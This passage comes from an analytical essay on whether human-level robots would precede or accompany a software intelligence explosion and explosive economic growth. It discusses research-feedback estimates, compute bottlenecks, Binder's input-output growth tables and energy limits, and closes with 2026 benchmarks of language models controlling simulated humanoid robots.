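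If nothing changed, the faster case would reach infinity after about 7.7 years. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that it would require the time for one trip round the loop to shrink towards zero. If each new system takes at least a month to train and test, for example, software can improve enormously but never reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord also describes forms of growth that are faster than any exponential but still never reach infinity in a finite time. Even without reaching infinity, a thousandfold improvement in six years would be enough to transform the world.

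Ord makes another point that matters more for premise 2. When A measures efficiency, the equation describes what he calls a "labour explosion", in which the same computers run more and more workers of the same quality. He regards this as a lower bound, because the workers could also try to make AI more intelligent. But an equation that describes only growth in the number of workers can't by itself establish the premise, which is about machine ability rising far beyond the human level.

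### Estimating the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both rates have been steady, because the extra effort must then have exactly offset the growing difficulty.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares two growth rates for recent AI. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, while the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell about 2.5-fold a year. His main evidence for that fall is the cost of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions, which he combines with three estimates based on training. On the logarithmic scale that growth calculations use, the rates are 0.86 for staff and 0.92 for computing efficiency. Dividing the efficiency rate by the staff rate gives 1.07, with a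 range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Other estimates lie on both sides of 1. Tadepalli lists 0.83 for computer chess, from work by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's figures of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. They warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that their measures of effort and progress are very imperfect. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, put the ratio between 1 and 4 and conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

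Chan and colleagues calculate how fast AI would improve if the higher figures are right. They average Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and start from a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half AI would be improving ten times as fast as now. They assume that AI does all the research and that neither data nor computing power runs short.

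The estimates may well be too high, because they come from years when companies were also buying far more computing power, and some gains credited to better software only appear at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but fairly little in small ones. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements that engineers make after a model's main training, and counting those would raise the ratio. With errors like these, nobody can tell a ratio of 0.9, at which progress would slow down, from one of 1.2, at which it would speed up.

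So Good was wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also argue that even AI that could do all AI research might not produce accelerating progress if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. They estimate that, for the loop to sustain itself before research is fully automated, each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The recent gain per point is around 9 per cent, and rising.

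### One more worker, or twenty million

A single human-level machine seems to add one worker to a world that already has billions. Nobody expects one more person, even one who becomes an AI researcher, to set off an intelligence explosion.

The usual reply is that a company can copy software and run it faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the figure could be about ten times too high or too low. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current models.

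Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden use different numbers in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In one of their scenarios, a company starts with 30,000 AI systems that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people. It ends with 30 million superintelligent ones that think 120 times as fast. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They guess that an explosion would probably compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and give about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years.

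This reply is good if the copied machine is already an expert. A robot plumber is not, so making more copies of it or running them faster would help much less. Walsh borrows Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but is still unlikely to play chess. Hutter also separates speed from intelligence, and he sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

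Tadepalli builds the same doubt into his equations. He points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible and splits progress into two parts. Efficiency determines how much work AI can do on the research tasks it has mastered, and capability determines what share of the tasks it can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by how fast people finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labor has to cover more and more tasks.

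He measures capability by the length of the tasks AI can complete. That length has been rising so fast that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When he draws the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49 per cent of cases. He warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, but it does show that an explosion can't be taken for granted even if AI keeps mastering new research tasks.

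Copies of the robot plumber's mind could label data or run routine tests. Whether they could do more would depend on the engineers who are extending the method, or on how well the copies can learn.

### Does computing power hold the loop back?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers, most of them AIs, but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. The AI researchers would also use chips that could have run experiments.

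Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how well one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is close to 0, extra thinking adds almost nothing without extra chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of σ for leading AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and got opposite answers from two models. In their main model, computing power and research labour are strong substitutes, so an explosion could happen on existing chips. Their other model accounts for the growing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest AI systems. In that model, σ is about 0, and progress can't take off unless computing power grows too.

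Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could support increasing numbers of both. Chan and colleagues think this doesn't solve the problem on its own. If a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run, an algorithm that makes both more efficient leaves that fraction unchanged. A better solution would be to learn more from small experiments. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and millions of AI researchers might get very good at it. But small experiments can mislead, as one would have badly understated the value of the transformer.

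The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be before its result can be trusted. AI companies must have plenty of evidence about that, but have published little of it. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so his 49 per cent would be lower if Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version is right.

Training time is a related limit. The longest training runs take three months or more, and adding researchers does not by itself shorten them. Companies can improve an existing model between runs, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, though nobody knows by how much.

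### Is there much room above us?

Even if AI can keep improving itself and has enough chips, each gain could be smaller than the last. Chalmers considers a series in which a 10 per cent improvement in intelligence leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Such a machine would improve for ever but never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than it was at the start. Walsh thinks progress in AI has mostly followed this pattern, with easy gains at first and great difficulty later. He doubts that self-improvement will lead to runaway growth in intelligence, but he still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of 2016.

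Chalmers answers that small differences in ability can make enormous differences to what someone designs. His example is Alan Turing, who was not vastly more intelligent than the average person by ordinary measures but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. The example supports the step from AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans) to AI++ (AI far more intelligent than humans). But it tends to weaken the case for the earlier step, from human-level AI to AI+, because it suggests that a machine of average human ability might contribute little.

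Hutter raises the possibility that intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and more intelligence doesn't help after that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, although no computer could work it out in full. Hutter and a colleague have defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition there is a most intelligent possible agent, though no real computer could run it. Hutter doubts that people are already fairly close to the limit but can't rule it out. He also finds a software-only explosion implausible, meaning one in which algorithms improve but the amount of computing power stays fixed.

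Whether growth in intelligence looks like an explosion also depends on how it is measured. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and there is no agreed reason to prefer one scale to the other. Hutter shows that a change of units can make a chess program's gradual approach to perfect play look like growth to infinity. He also suggests that nobody might notice an explosion. If a simulated society and its surroundings sped up together, its inhabitants would feel no difference, and the society would eventually look like noise to outsiders.

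Chalmers avoids this problem by not measuring intelligence. He considers any ability that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that same ability. Programming might be one. If programming ability explodes, other abilities will explode too, but only those that increase with it. This seems right, and it makes the claim about robots considerably harder to defend. Mathematical ability may well increase with programming ability, but it is much less obvious that the ability to loosen a corroded nut by feel would. Chan and colleagues allow that an explosion could leave AI superhuman in some sciences but not at handling objects. Cunningham and colleagues go further, saying that AI could rapidly get better at AI research without a matching improvement in most other economically valuable work.

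### Hanson's small advances and Szabo's specialists

Robin Hanson expects rapid growth, but not from a single machine that improves itself. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he argued that most progress comes from many small advances by different people in different firms, who buy, copy and build on each other's work. One AI project would be a tiny part of that economy and would need the rest of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a few changes in brain design, rather than trade, separated people from chimpanzees and opened up whole fields at once. He argued that an AI might find more such changes.

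AI development since then has partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Single networks have become good at programming, translation and mathematics all at once, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. But they came from huge investment by several rival companies that quickly adopt each other's methods, much as Hanson would have expected.

Hanson's view still leads to a world very different from today's. According to Hutter's summary, Hanson notes that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since industrialization. He thinks another such jump could bring doublings every month or even every week. Robot plumbers fit more easily into his view than into Yudkowsky's, because in Hanson's view machines take over work gradually. They might appear well before the jump was complete.

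Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, rejects the idea of a general machine mind. People have been automating pieces of intelligence for centuries, first arithmetic, then accounting and typesetting. Each piece grew explosively for a while and then levelled off. Szabo expects this pattern to continue because modern economies run on extreme specialisation. He thinks that even if someone built a general intelligence, specialised machines would soundly beat it in the marketplace.

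Much of Szabo's argument for specialisation looks weaker now that one language model does jobs that used to need many separate programs. It still makes sense for physical work, since a dishwasher is a better choice than a humanoid robot for washing dishes. But specialisation doesn't stop AI from improving AI, because a machine that was brilliant at AI research and hopeless at everything else could still do it. Szabo's argument, if it succeeds, only removes the need for the machine to be general.

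His point about learning is better. He argues that machine learning works best where a computer can simulate the problem accurately, and that most of the real world is hard to simulate. Progress should therefore be fast in some fields and slow in others. Software is about as favourable a field as there could be, because a program can run in testing exactly as it would in use, whereas the inside of an old bathroom wall is very hard to simulate.

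### A loop without a body

Every step in the software loop can be done on a computer, so developers don't need to wait for robots that can handle physical tasks, and they have strong commercial reasons not to. The theory therefore gives more support to an explosion that comes before the robots than to one that arrives with them.

If the singularity came first, robots could not be its cause. The two could still arrive at about the same time if superhuman AI solved the problems of robot hands within ten years, but the growth equation cannot predict how long that would take.

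Robots would contribute to an intelligence explosion only if computing power is the obstacle. If Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model is correct, AI researchers would soon lack the computing power for the experiments they need, and progress would depend on making more chips. That requires mines, power stations and chip factories, where robots could speed up the work. The intelligence explosion would then have to wait for something like an industrial explosion, and the two might well happen at the same time.

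If the ratio λ/β stays below 1, human-level AI does not set off an explosion through software alone. AI would keep improving, but more slowly each year, while engineers worked on robot hands. Families could then have robot plumbers in a fairly ordinary world, unless the number of robots was itself enough to change the economy.

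## Growth calculations: what an economy with robot workers could do

Premise 3 holds that robots of no more than human ability would set off explosive growth by building more of themselves.

Ordinary machines don't have this effect, because they need people to operate them. Economists usually say that production needs capital (tools, machines and buildings), labour and ideas. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains that doubling both capital and labour should double output, since you could build and staff a second copy of everything. Doubling capital alone does much less. In a bakery with ten bakers, the first ten ovens add a lot of output and the next ten add very little. Companies can build more ovens quickly, but a new baker takes about twenty years to grow up.

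In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that land was the bottleneck for most of history, until the Industrial Revolution shifted it to labour. If factories can make workers, labour may stop being the bottleneck. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the economic models and found that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if machines did no research.

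The incentive to build such workers would be strong. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses today's price of about $100,000 for the best humanoids and still estimates a payback time of less than six months.

Both figures are too optimistic for a robot plumber, since few families want plumbing work done at night. At 2,000 hours a year, a normal working year for a person, Binder's robot would take six months to pay for itself. Payback time also differs from doubling time, because a robot that has earned $30,000 hasn't yet built another robot. Building one takes steel, motors, electricity and a factory, so the speed of an industrial explosion depends on how fast the whole supply chain can copy itself. The wages each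 robot saves would also fall as robots became common.

### Binder's calculation

Binder estimates that speed from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

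John von Neumann, whose remark about a singularity Ulam recorded, also worked out how to find the fastest growth such an economy could sustain. In his model, as *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* describes it, all goods grow at one constant rate, and the problem is to find the highest feasible rate. Binder's version, set out in his technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, comes down to one equation:

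x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is the materials the industries use up, and Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment. B records how much capital each dollar of yearly output requires, so gBx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. People consume nothing, so the von Neumann growth rate is the g at which these three uses take up everything the economy makes.

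For example, suppose an economy has only one industry, in which each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts, and takes 80 cents' worth of machinery to produce. The remaining 50 cents of output can buy new machinery, which adds capacity at a rate of about 62 per cent a year. Because the new machinery also starts producing, the industry doubles in about 13 months.

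The real tables give a similar result. With free labour and today's factory hours, the calculated US growth rate is 0.61 a year, so output doubles in 1.1 years. Binder then adds costs one at a time. The table below gives the doubling time in years, and each row also includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Costs included | Today's factory hours | Round the clock, with normal stoppages | Round the clock, no stoppages |
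|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Dearer mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume roughly half of what is left over | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Producing robots would hardly slow growth, because they would make up only 1.4 per cent of output in an economy growing at its maximum rate. Buildings and machinery matter far more. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries and got similar results.

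In his essay, Binder sums this up as the economy doubling in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. For an economy that reinvests half its output, he gives a doubling time of 20 months. The table's figure, which also includes delays and more expensive energy, is 2.2 years. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, doubles in two years and eight months. All the table's doubling times are shorter than that except the three years for an economy that keeps today's factory hours and consumes half its surplus.

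These are maximum rates, and they depend on AI that can do every job in the supply chain and on someone directing output to the industries that most need it. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Premise 3 holds that the explosion would actually follow, so it requires the explosion to be likely as well as possible.

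Binder's figures could also underestimate growth, because factories designed for people contain many things robots don't need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves these out of the calculation and allows older production methods. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each ton of steel, so it is the better design when labour is almost free. With changes like these, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months without any new technology.

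### The first few years

In an economy built for growth, machinery would have to rise from about 1 per cent of US output to 17 per cent, and construction from under 5 per cent to almost 20. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change industry by industry, without letting people's consumption fall below today's level. Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. In the model, energy output doubles in about four years and doubles again in about two more, and there are more than 20 million robots by the fourth year.

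The boom might not feel like abundance at first. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise, and more people might take factory jobs during the boom.

An economy that doubles in four years grows by an average of about 19 per cent a year, and one that doubles in two years grows by about 41 per cent. By the usual definition, explosive growth would not begin until about four years after robots became able to do all the work, and families could have robot plumbers during that time.

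How long this period lasts depends partly on how much investors put into the robot economy. In Binder's simplest model, the first doubling takes about five years if they invest 13 per cent of GDP every year, and about twelve if they invest 0.1 per cent. Twelve years is longer than the ten-year limit for arriving together, but such low investment is hard to imagine if a robot really pays for itself in six weeks.

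### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Binder starts from AI that can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, starts from an earlier stage, when AI can think well but still needs people to do physical work.

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI directs human workers. An inexperienced plumber might wear a camera and an earpiece, and the AI would tell her where to cut. They guess that this could double the output of individual workers, that better-run firms could triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten.

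The tripling looks high because it comes from the gap between top and average firms, and some of that gap has nothing to do with management. Binder attributes only about a third of the spread in productivity between factories to things AI could fix, and the rest to pricing, location and measurement error.

Robots replace the human workers in the second stage. No single robot has to be able to build another, as long as all the robots and factories together can. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling by self-replicating robots would take about a year, and they get there in two ways:

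- US manufacturing in 2022 produced about half as much value as its capital was worth, so it could replace that capital in about two years. Working day and night under better management would shorten this.
- A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. Having to build new factories quickly raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and free AI labour brings it back to about one.

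They call the note rough, and its appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades", so doubling every year is towards the fast end of what they expect.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things can generally copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit on how fast machines could double theirs. This is speculative because it extrapolates from fruit flies and rats, which can't build things like power stations.

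The doubling time shrinks between these stages because of experience curves, which show how costs fall as an industry makes more of something. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make them twice as fast. Across the whole economy, production has to double about three times for costs to halve, and Davidson and Hadshar think the figure for robots is between one and five. Suppose it is three, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on. The series adds up to six years, at which point the number of robots would be infinite.

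Physical limits would stop it well before then. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as anyone has built. Reaching that number would take thirty doublings. They admit that the slowest-improving machine or building could set the pace of the whole process. The acceleration is the least reliable part of their account, but premise 3 doesn't depend on it, since steady yearly doubling is already explosive.

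Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion, because AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work, leaves better records to learn from, and happens entirely on computers. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it finishes training, whereas millions of robots would take years to build. Robots could still cause the industrial explosion even if the intelligence explosion comes first.

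### If people still have to do one task in 20

Robots might learn to do almost every task but remain unable to do the rest. Suppose every product in a factory takes 20 tasks, with five people on each. Robots take over 19 of the tasks, and the 95 people who did them move to the last one. That task now has 100 people instead of five, so 20 times as much of it can be done. The robots can keep up on the other 19 tasks, so output rises 20-fold, but it can't rise further without more people.

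Binder uses this example to argue that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not matter much. A 20-fold rise is more than four doublings, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. The arithmetic is right, and growth on that scale within a decade would be explosive even if it then stopped. But the example works only if all the displaced workers can do the remaining task. If that task is freeing corroded pipes by feel, they may need years of training.

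The 20-fold limit applies when σ, the elasticity of substitution, is zero, meaning that no task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3. Suppose people do every task in an economy until machines take over 95 per cent of them at no cost. With σ at 0.3, output rises about 72-fold if the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, but only about 3.6-fold if they stay idle.

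### Weak links

Televisions and food have become cheap, but health care and education haven't, because they still depend on people's time. Such services take a growing share of income and slow growth, as The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* explains. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and concluded that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth.

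Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks weak links and simulate their effect on growth. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and explodes around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. They say people will probably do some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

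Some critics object to the timing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because its author expects automation sooner than in even Jones's fastest scenario. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how much importance each group gives to weak links.

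The claim about robots depends less on when the machines arrive than on what happens once they exist. Mobile human-level AI could do physical work such as rewiring a building. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines can do every task. Binder similarly writes that predictions of slow growth are implicitly predictions that full automation won't happen. The weak-link models give good reason to expect such machines to come late, but they don't show that growth would stay moderate afterwards.

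One kind of weak link would remain even with perfect robots. People may want a human nurse, singer or babysitter, and as everything else became cheap, they might spend most of their money on human company. Binder accepts this but replies that babysitters aren't needed to build factories. He also measures physical output instead of GDP, because falling prices would make GDP very hard to interpret. The economist Phil Trammell goes further in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* and says that real GDP "is not a quantity". Steel and electricity output could double every year while official growth figures stayed much lower, so people might disagree about whether an explosion was happening.

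### Cheap minds and scarce bodies

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), neuroscientist Konrad Kording and labour economist Ioana Marinescu argue that the economic gains from intelligence level off. They divide production into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work needs bodies and equipment. Each sector needs the other. If the physical sector stays the same size, extra intelligence improves its work by less and less.

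Körding and Marinescu use baseball to illustrate the limits of intelligence in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*. An infinitely clever batter would still miss some balls, because some are out of reach and others are too fast. They add that large American manufacturing projects take more than two years to build, however good the plans are. In one simulation, wages rise for a while and then level off, even though AI capital doubles every six months.

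The result depends on how easily intelligence can replace physical output. Nobody has measured that directly, so Kording and Marinescu borrow a figure from studies of how manufacturers replace workers with machines. A reader of the article raised the more basic objection that AI could design robots and the factories that make them, and the physical sector would then grow too.

That objection is decisive for mobile human-level AI. Saturation is a strong argument against explosive growth from chatbots because they don't add physical labor, as robots would. Slow construction is still a problem, but Binder accounts for it. Even if buildings came into use two years after their materials were ready, his round-the-clock economy would double in about a year and five months.

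### Energy, minerals and land

Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so ore could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Copper is the metal most likely to cause trouble. The average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent now, and an economy ten times today's size would have to use far poorer ore. But aluminium is plentiful and can replace copper in most wiring. In the appendices to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that the mining capital needed per ton of copper would only roughly triple by the time the economy reached that size, though he warns that the estimate becomes unreliable at that scale.

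Oil is harder to replace. Building a fourfold larger economy with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would severely damage the climate. Solar or nuclear power would lengthen Binder's round-the-clock doubling time from about 11 months to between 17 and 19. One reader objected that he had allowed only four hours of battery storage, which wouldn't last the night, and Binder agreed. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which looks at energy in more detail, describes thin solar panels, not yet made at scale, that last a year instead of 25 and could, with storage and power lines, produce enough energy to replace themselves in about ten days.

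Several readers thought computer chips would be the bottleneck, since the most advanced ones need a long and delicate supply chain. Binder doubts it, because chips are a small part of the capital in his calculation. But he says he hasn't looked closely, and that the problem may be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. The objection is still open, because a maker of advanced chips can't simply order twice as many of the machines that print them.

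Land sets the final limit on solar power. The world uses about 18 terawatts, and Binder calculates that panels on all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000, a little over eight doublings. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a higher limit of about 3,000 times today's energy use, or between eleven and twelve doublings. People would presumably want to keep most of the land, but using a tenth of it would still allow about five doublings on Binder's figures. That is enough for an industrial explosion, but not for one that lasts very long.

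### Customers and governments

Economic growth requires demand for what is produced. One reader of Binder's series asked who would be buying a car every other day. Consumers could absorb the first few doublings of output, since giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Growth beyond that would need other sources of demand. Another reader suggested arms races, which have no natural limit.

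Governments could also slow growth, though Binder thinks they could not prevent an industrial explosion. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and a country that went without them would fall behind its rivals. When output doubles every year, a country two years ahead produces four times as much. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a summary of an interview with Binder, reports that he expects output to double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

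This argument is persuasive about a permanent ban but less so about a delay. A ten-year delay would be enough to separate robot plumbers from explosive growth, and governments could cause one without banning robots, by licensing household robots while being slow to approve mines, power lines and factories. Most of the growth in Binder's model comes from those industries, and none comes from plumbing repairs. Körding and Marinescu recommend slowing automation to protect wages, which would give governments a popular reason for the delay. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) also warns that what machines can do and what firms adopt have differed substantially in the past.

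Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error, since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for forecasting the date of the explosion. But a few years matter a good deal to the claim about robots, which concerns the time between the arrival of human-level robots and the explosion.

### Would yearly doubling be a singularity?

Output that doubles every year grows by 100 per cent a year, more than three times the threshold for explosive growth. Growth that fast would be a singularity in that sense, provided that it is measured in physical output.

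Economic growth from robot workers would not by itself be an intelligence explosion, though it might lead to one. Binder expects that within a few doublings of the economy, AI minds will far outnumber human ones and their inventions will transform production again.

It is less clear whether it would be a loss of predictability. Binder can predict how much machinery and electricity a robot economy would make in its sixth year, but nobody could make such a prediction about the time after Vinge's singularity. His tables don't cover who would own the robots or how governments would treat everyone else.

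Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so it is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

### How expensive would the robots have to be?

Human-level robots could exist without an industrial explosion if they cost too much. Binder tests a case in which robots and computing both cost ten times his main estimate, so that each body costs $300,000. At today's factory hours the economy still doubles in 2.1 years. Extending the trend in his figures gives a rough idea of the price at which growth would fall below 30 per cent a year, if computing costs rose in step:

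| | All output reinvested | Half of output consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Today's factory hours | about $450,000 a robot | about $60,000 |
| Round the clock, with normal stoppages | about $800,000 | about $220,000 |

Construction delays would lower all four prices. Binder's main estimate of $30,000 is well below them, but $60,000 is not an absurd price for a machine that can do anything a person can. Whether human-level robots bring explosive growth could depend on how much people choose to consume.

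A robot's computing hardware could cost more than its body. Binder relies on an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith of the computing power needed to match a human brain. At the central figure, a robot working day and night needs about $14,000 worth of data centre. But the plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, and at the top each robot would need about $1.4 million worth. Human-level robots would then exist, and people would use them for dangerous or very well-paid work, but humans would still do jobs such as plumbing.

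Durability matters as much as price. A $30,000 robot that breaks down for good after six weeks of continuous work has cost $30 an hour, the same as the person it replaced. One that lasts a year costs about $3.40 an hour. A $1 million robot that works day and night for five years costs about $23 an hour, still less than a person. It would do about $260,000 of work a year, but $200,000 of that would be needed to replace it. The remaining $60,000 would buy only about 6 per cent more robots a year, so their number would take 11 years to double. Human-level robots could therefore be profitable without causing an industrial explosion.

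Robots can also depend on people because they are unreliable. If someone has to spend three minutes helping a robot for every hour it works, one person can look after 20 robots, and the limit is the same as with one task in 20. At 15 minutes, one person can look after four. Robot plumbers like these could spread widely in an ordinary economy, but they wouldn't count as mobile human-level AI because they regularly need human help.

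For human-level robots to spend more than ten years in an ordinary economy, high prices would also have to last, unless something other than price, such as regulation, held growth back. Mass production should make robot bodies cheaper, and Binder notes that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability is falling rapidly. If that cost halved every year, even AI that was 100 times too expensive to run would become affordable in about seven years.

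## Controlled tests of AI systems on physical tasks

The growth calculations assume robots that can already do the work. Nobody has built such robots, but experiments from the past year test two ideas about how they might arrive. If premise 1 is right, a robot without general intelligence should do badly at physical work in unfamiliar places. If Binder is right that AGI could learn to run robots, language models should get better at controlling robots as their other abilities improve.

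### Language models at the controls

In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine language models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model wrote code to direct the robot while separate software kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, then attempted the tasks in scenes with new layouts and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts.

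Results varied widely by task. All nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, and Astra also mastered a toy piano and an abacus. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack. Gripping was a persistent problem. Every time a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate trial, the testers warned the models that a dish was fragile, but seven of the nine still broke it at least once.

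The ranking is similar to the models' ranking in general ability, though not identical. On Artificial Analysis's general index that month, Claude Fable 5.2 came first, Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third. With the robot, Astra beat Fable by 13.5 points and Neon came fifth. Different versions of the same model make a better comparison. These are mean scores out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished tasks:

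| Model | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Astra | 46.1 (version 6) | 71.0 (version 6.2) |
| GPT Sol | 33.1 (version 6.1) | 53.7 (version 6.2) |
| Claude Fable | 29.1 (version 5.1) | 57.5 (version 5.2) |

All three are general-purpose models, and each gained more than 20 points from an update. Binder would predict these gains, although the companies may also have added robot data to the training.

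A larger academic test gives similar support. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI agents on 456 hard simulated tasks, including assembling furniture, untying knots and catching balls. Given only the information a real robot's sensors would provide, the older GPT-6 Astra solved 34 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon solved 24 per cent. The other five agents, which ran on four Chinese models and a smaller Google one, each solved 10 per cent or less. The test may understate Astra's lead, because the researchers had removed many tasks that a related OpenAI model could already do.

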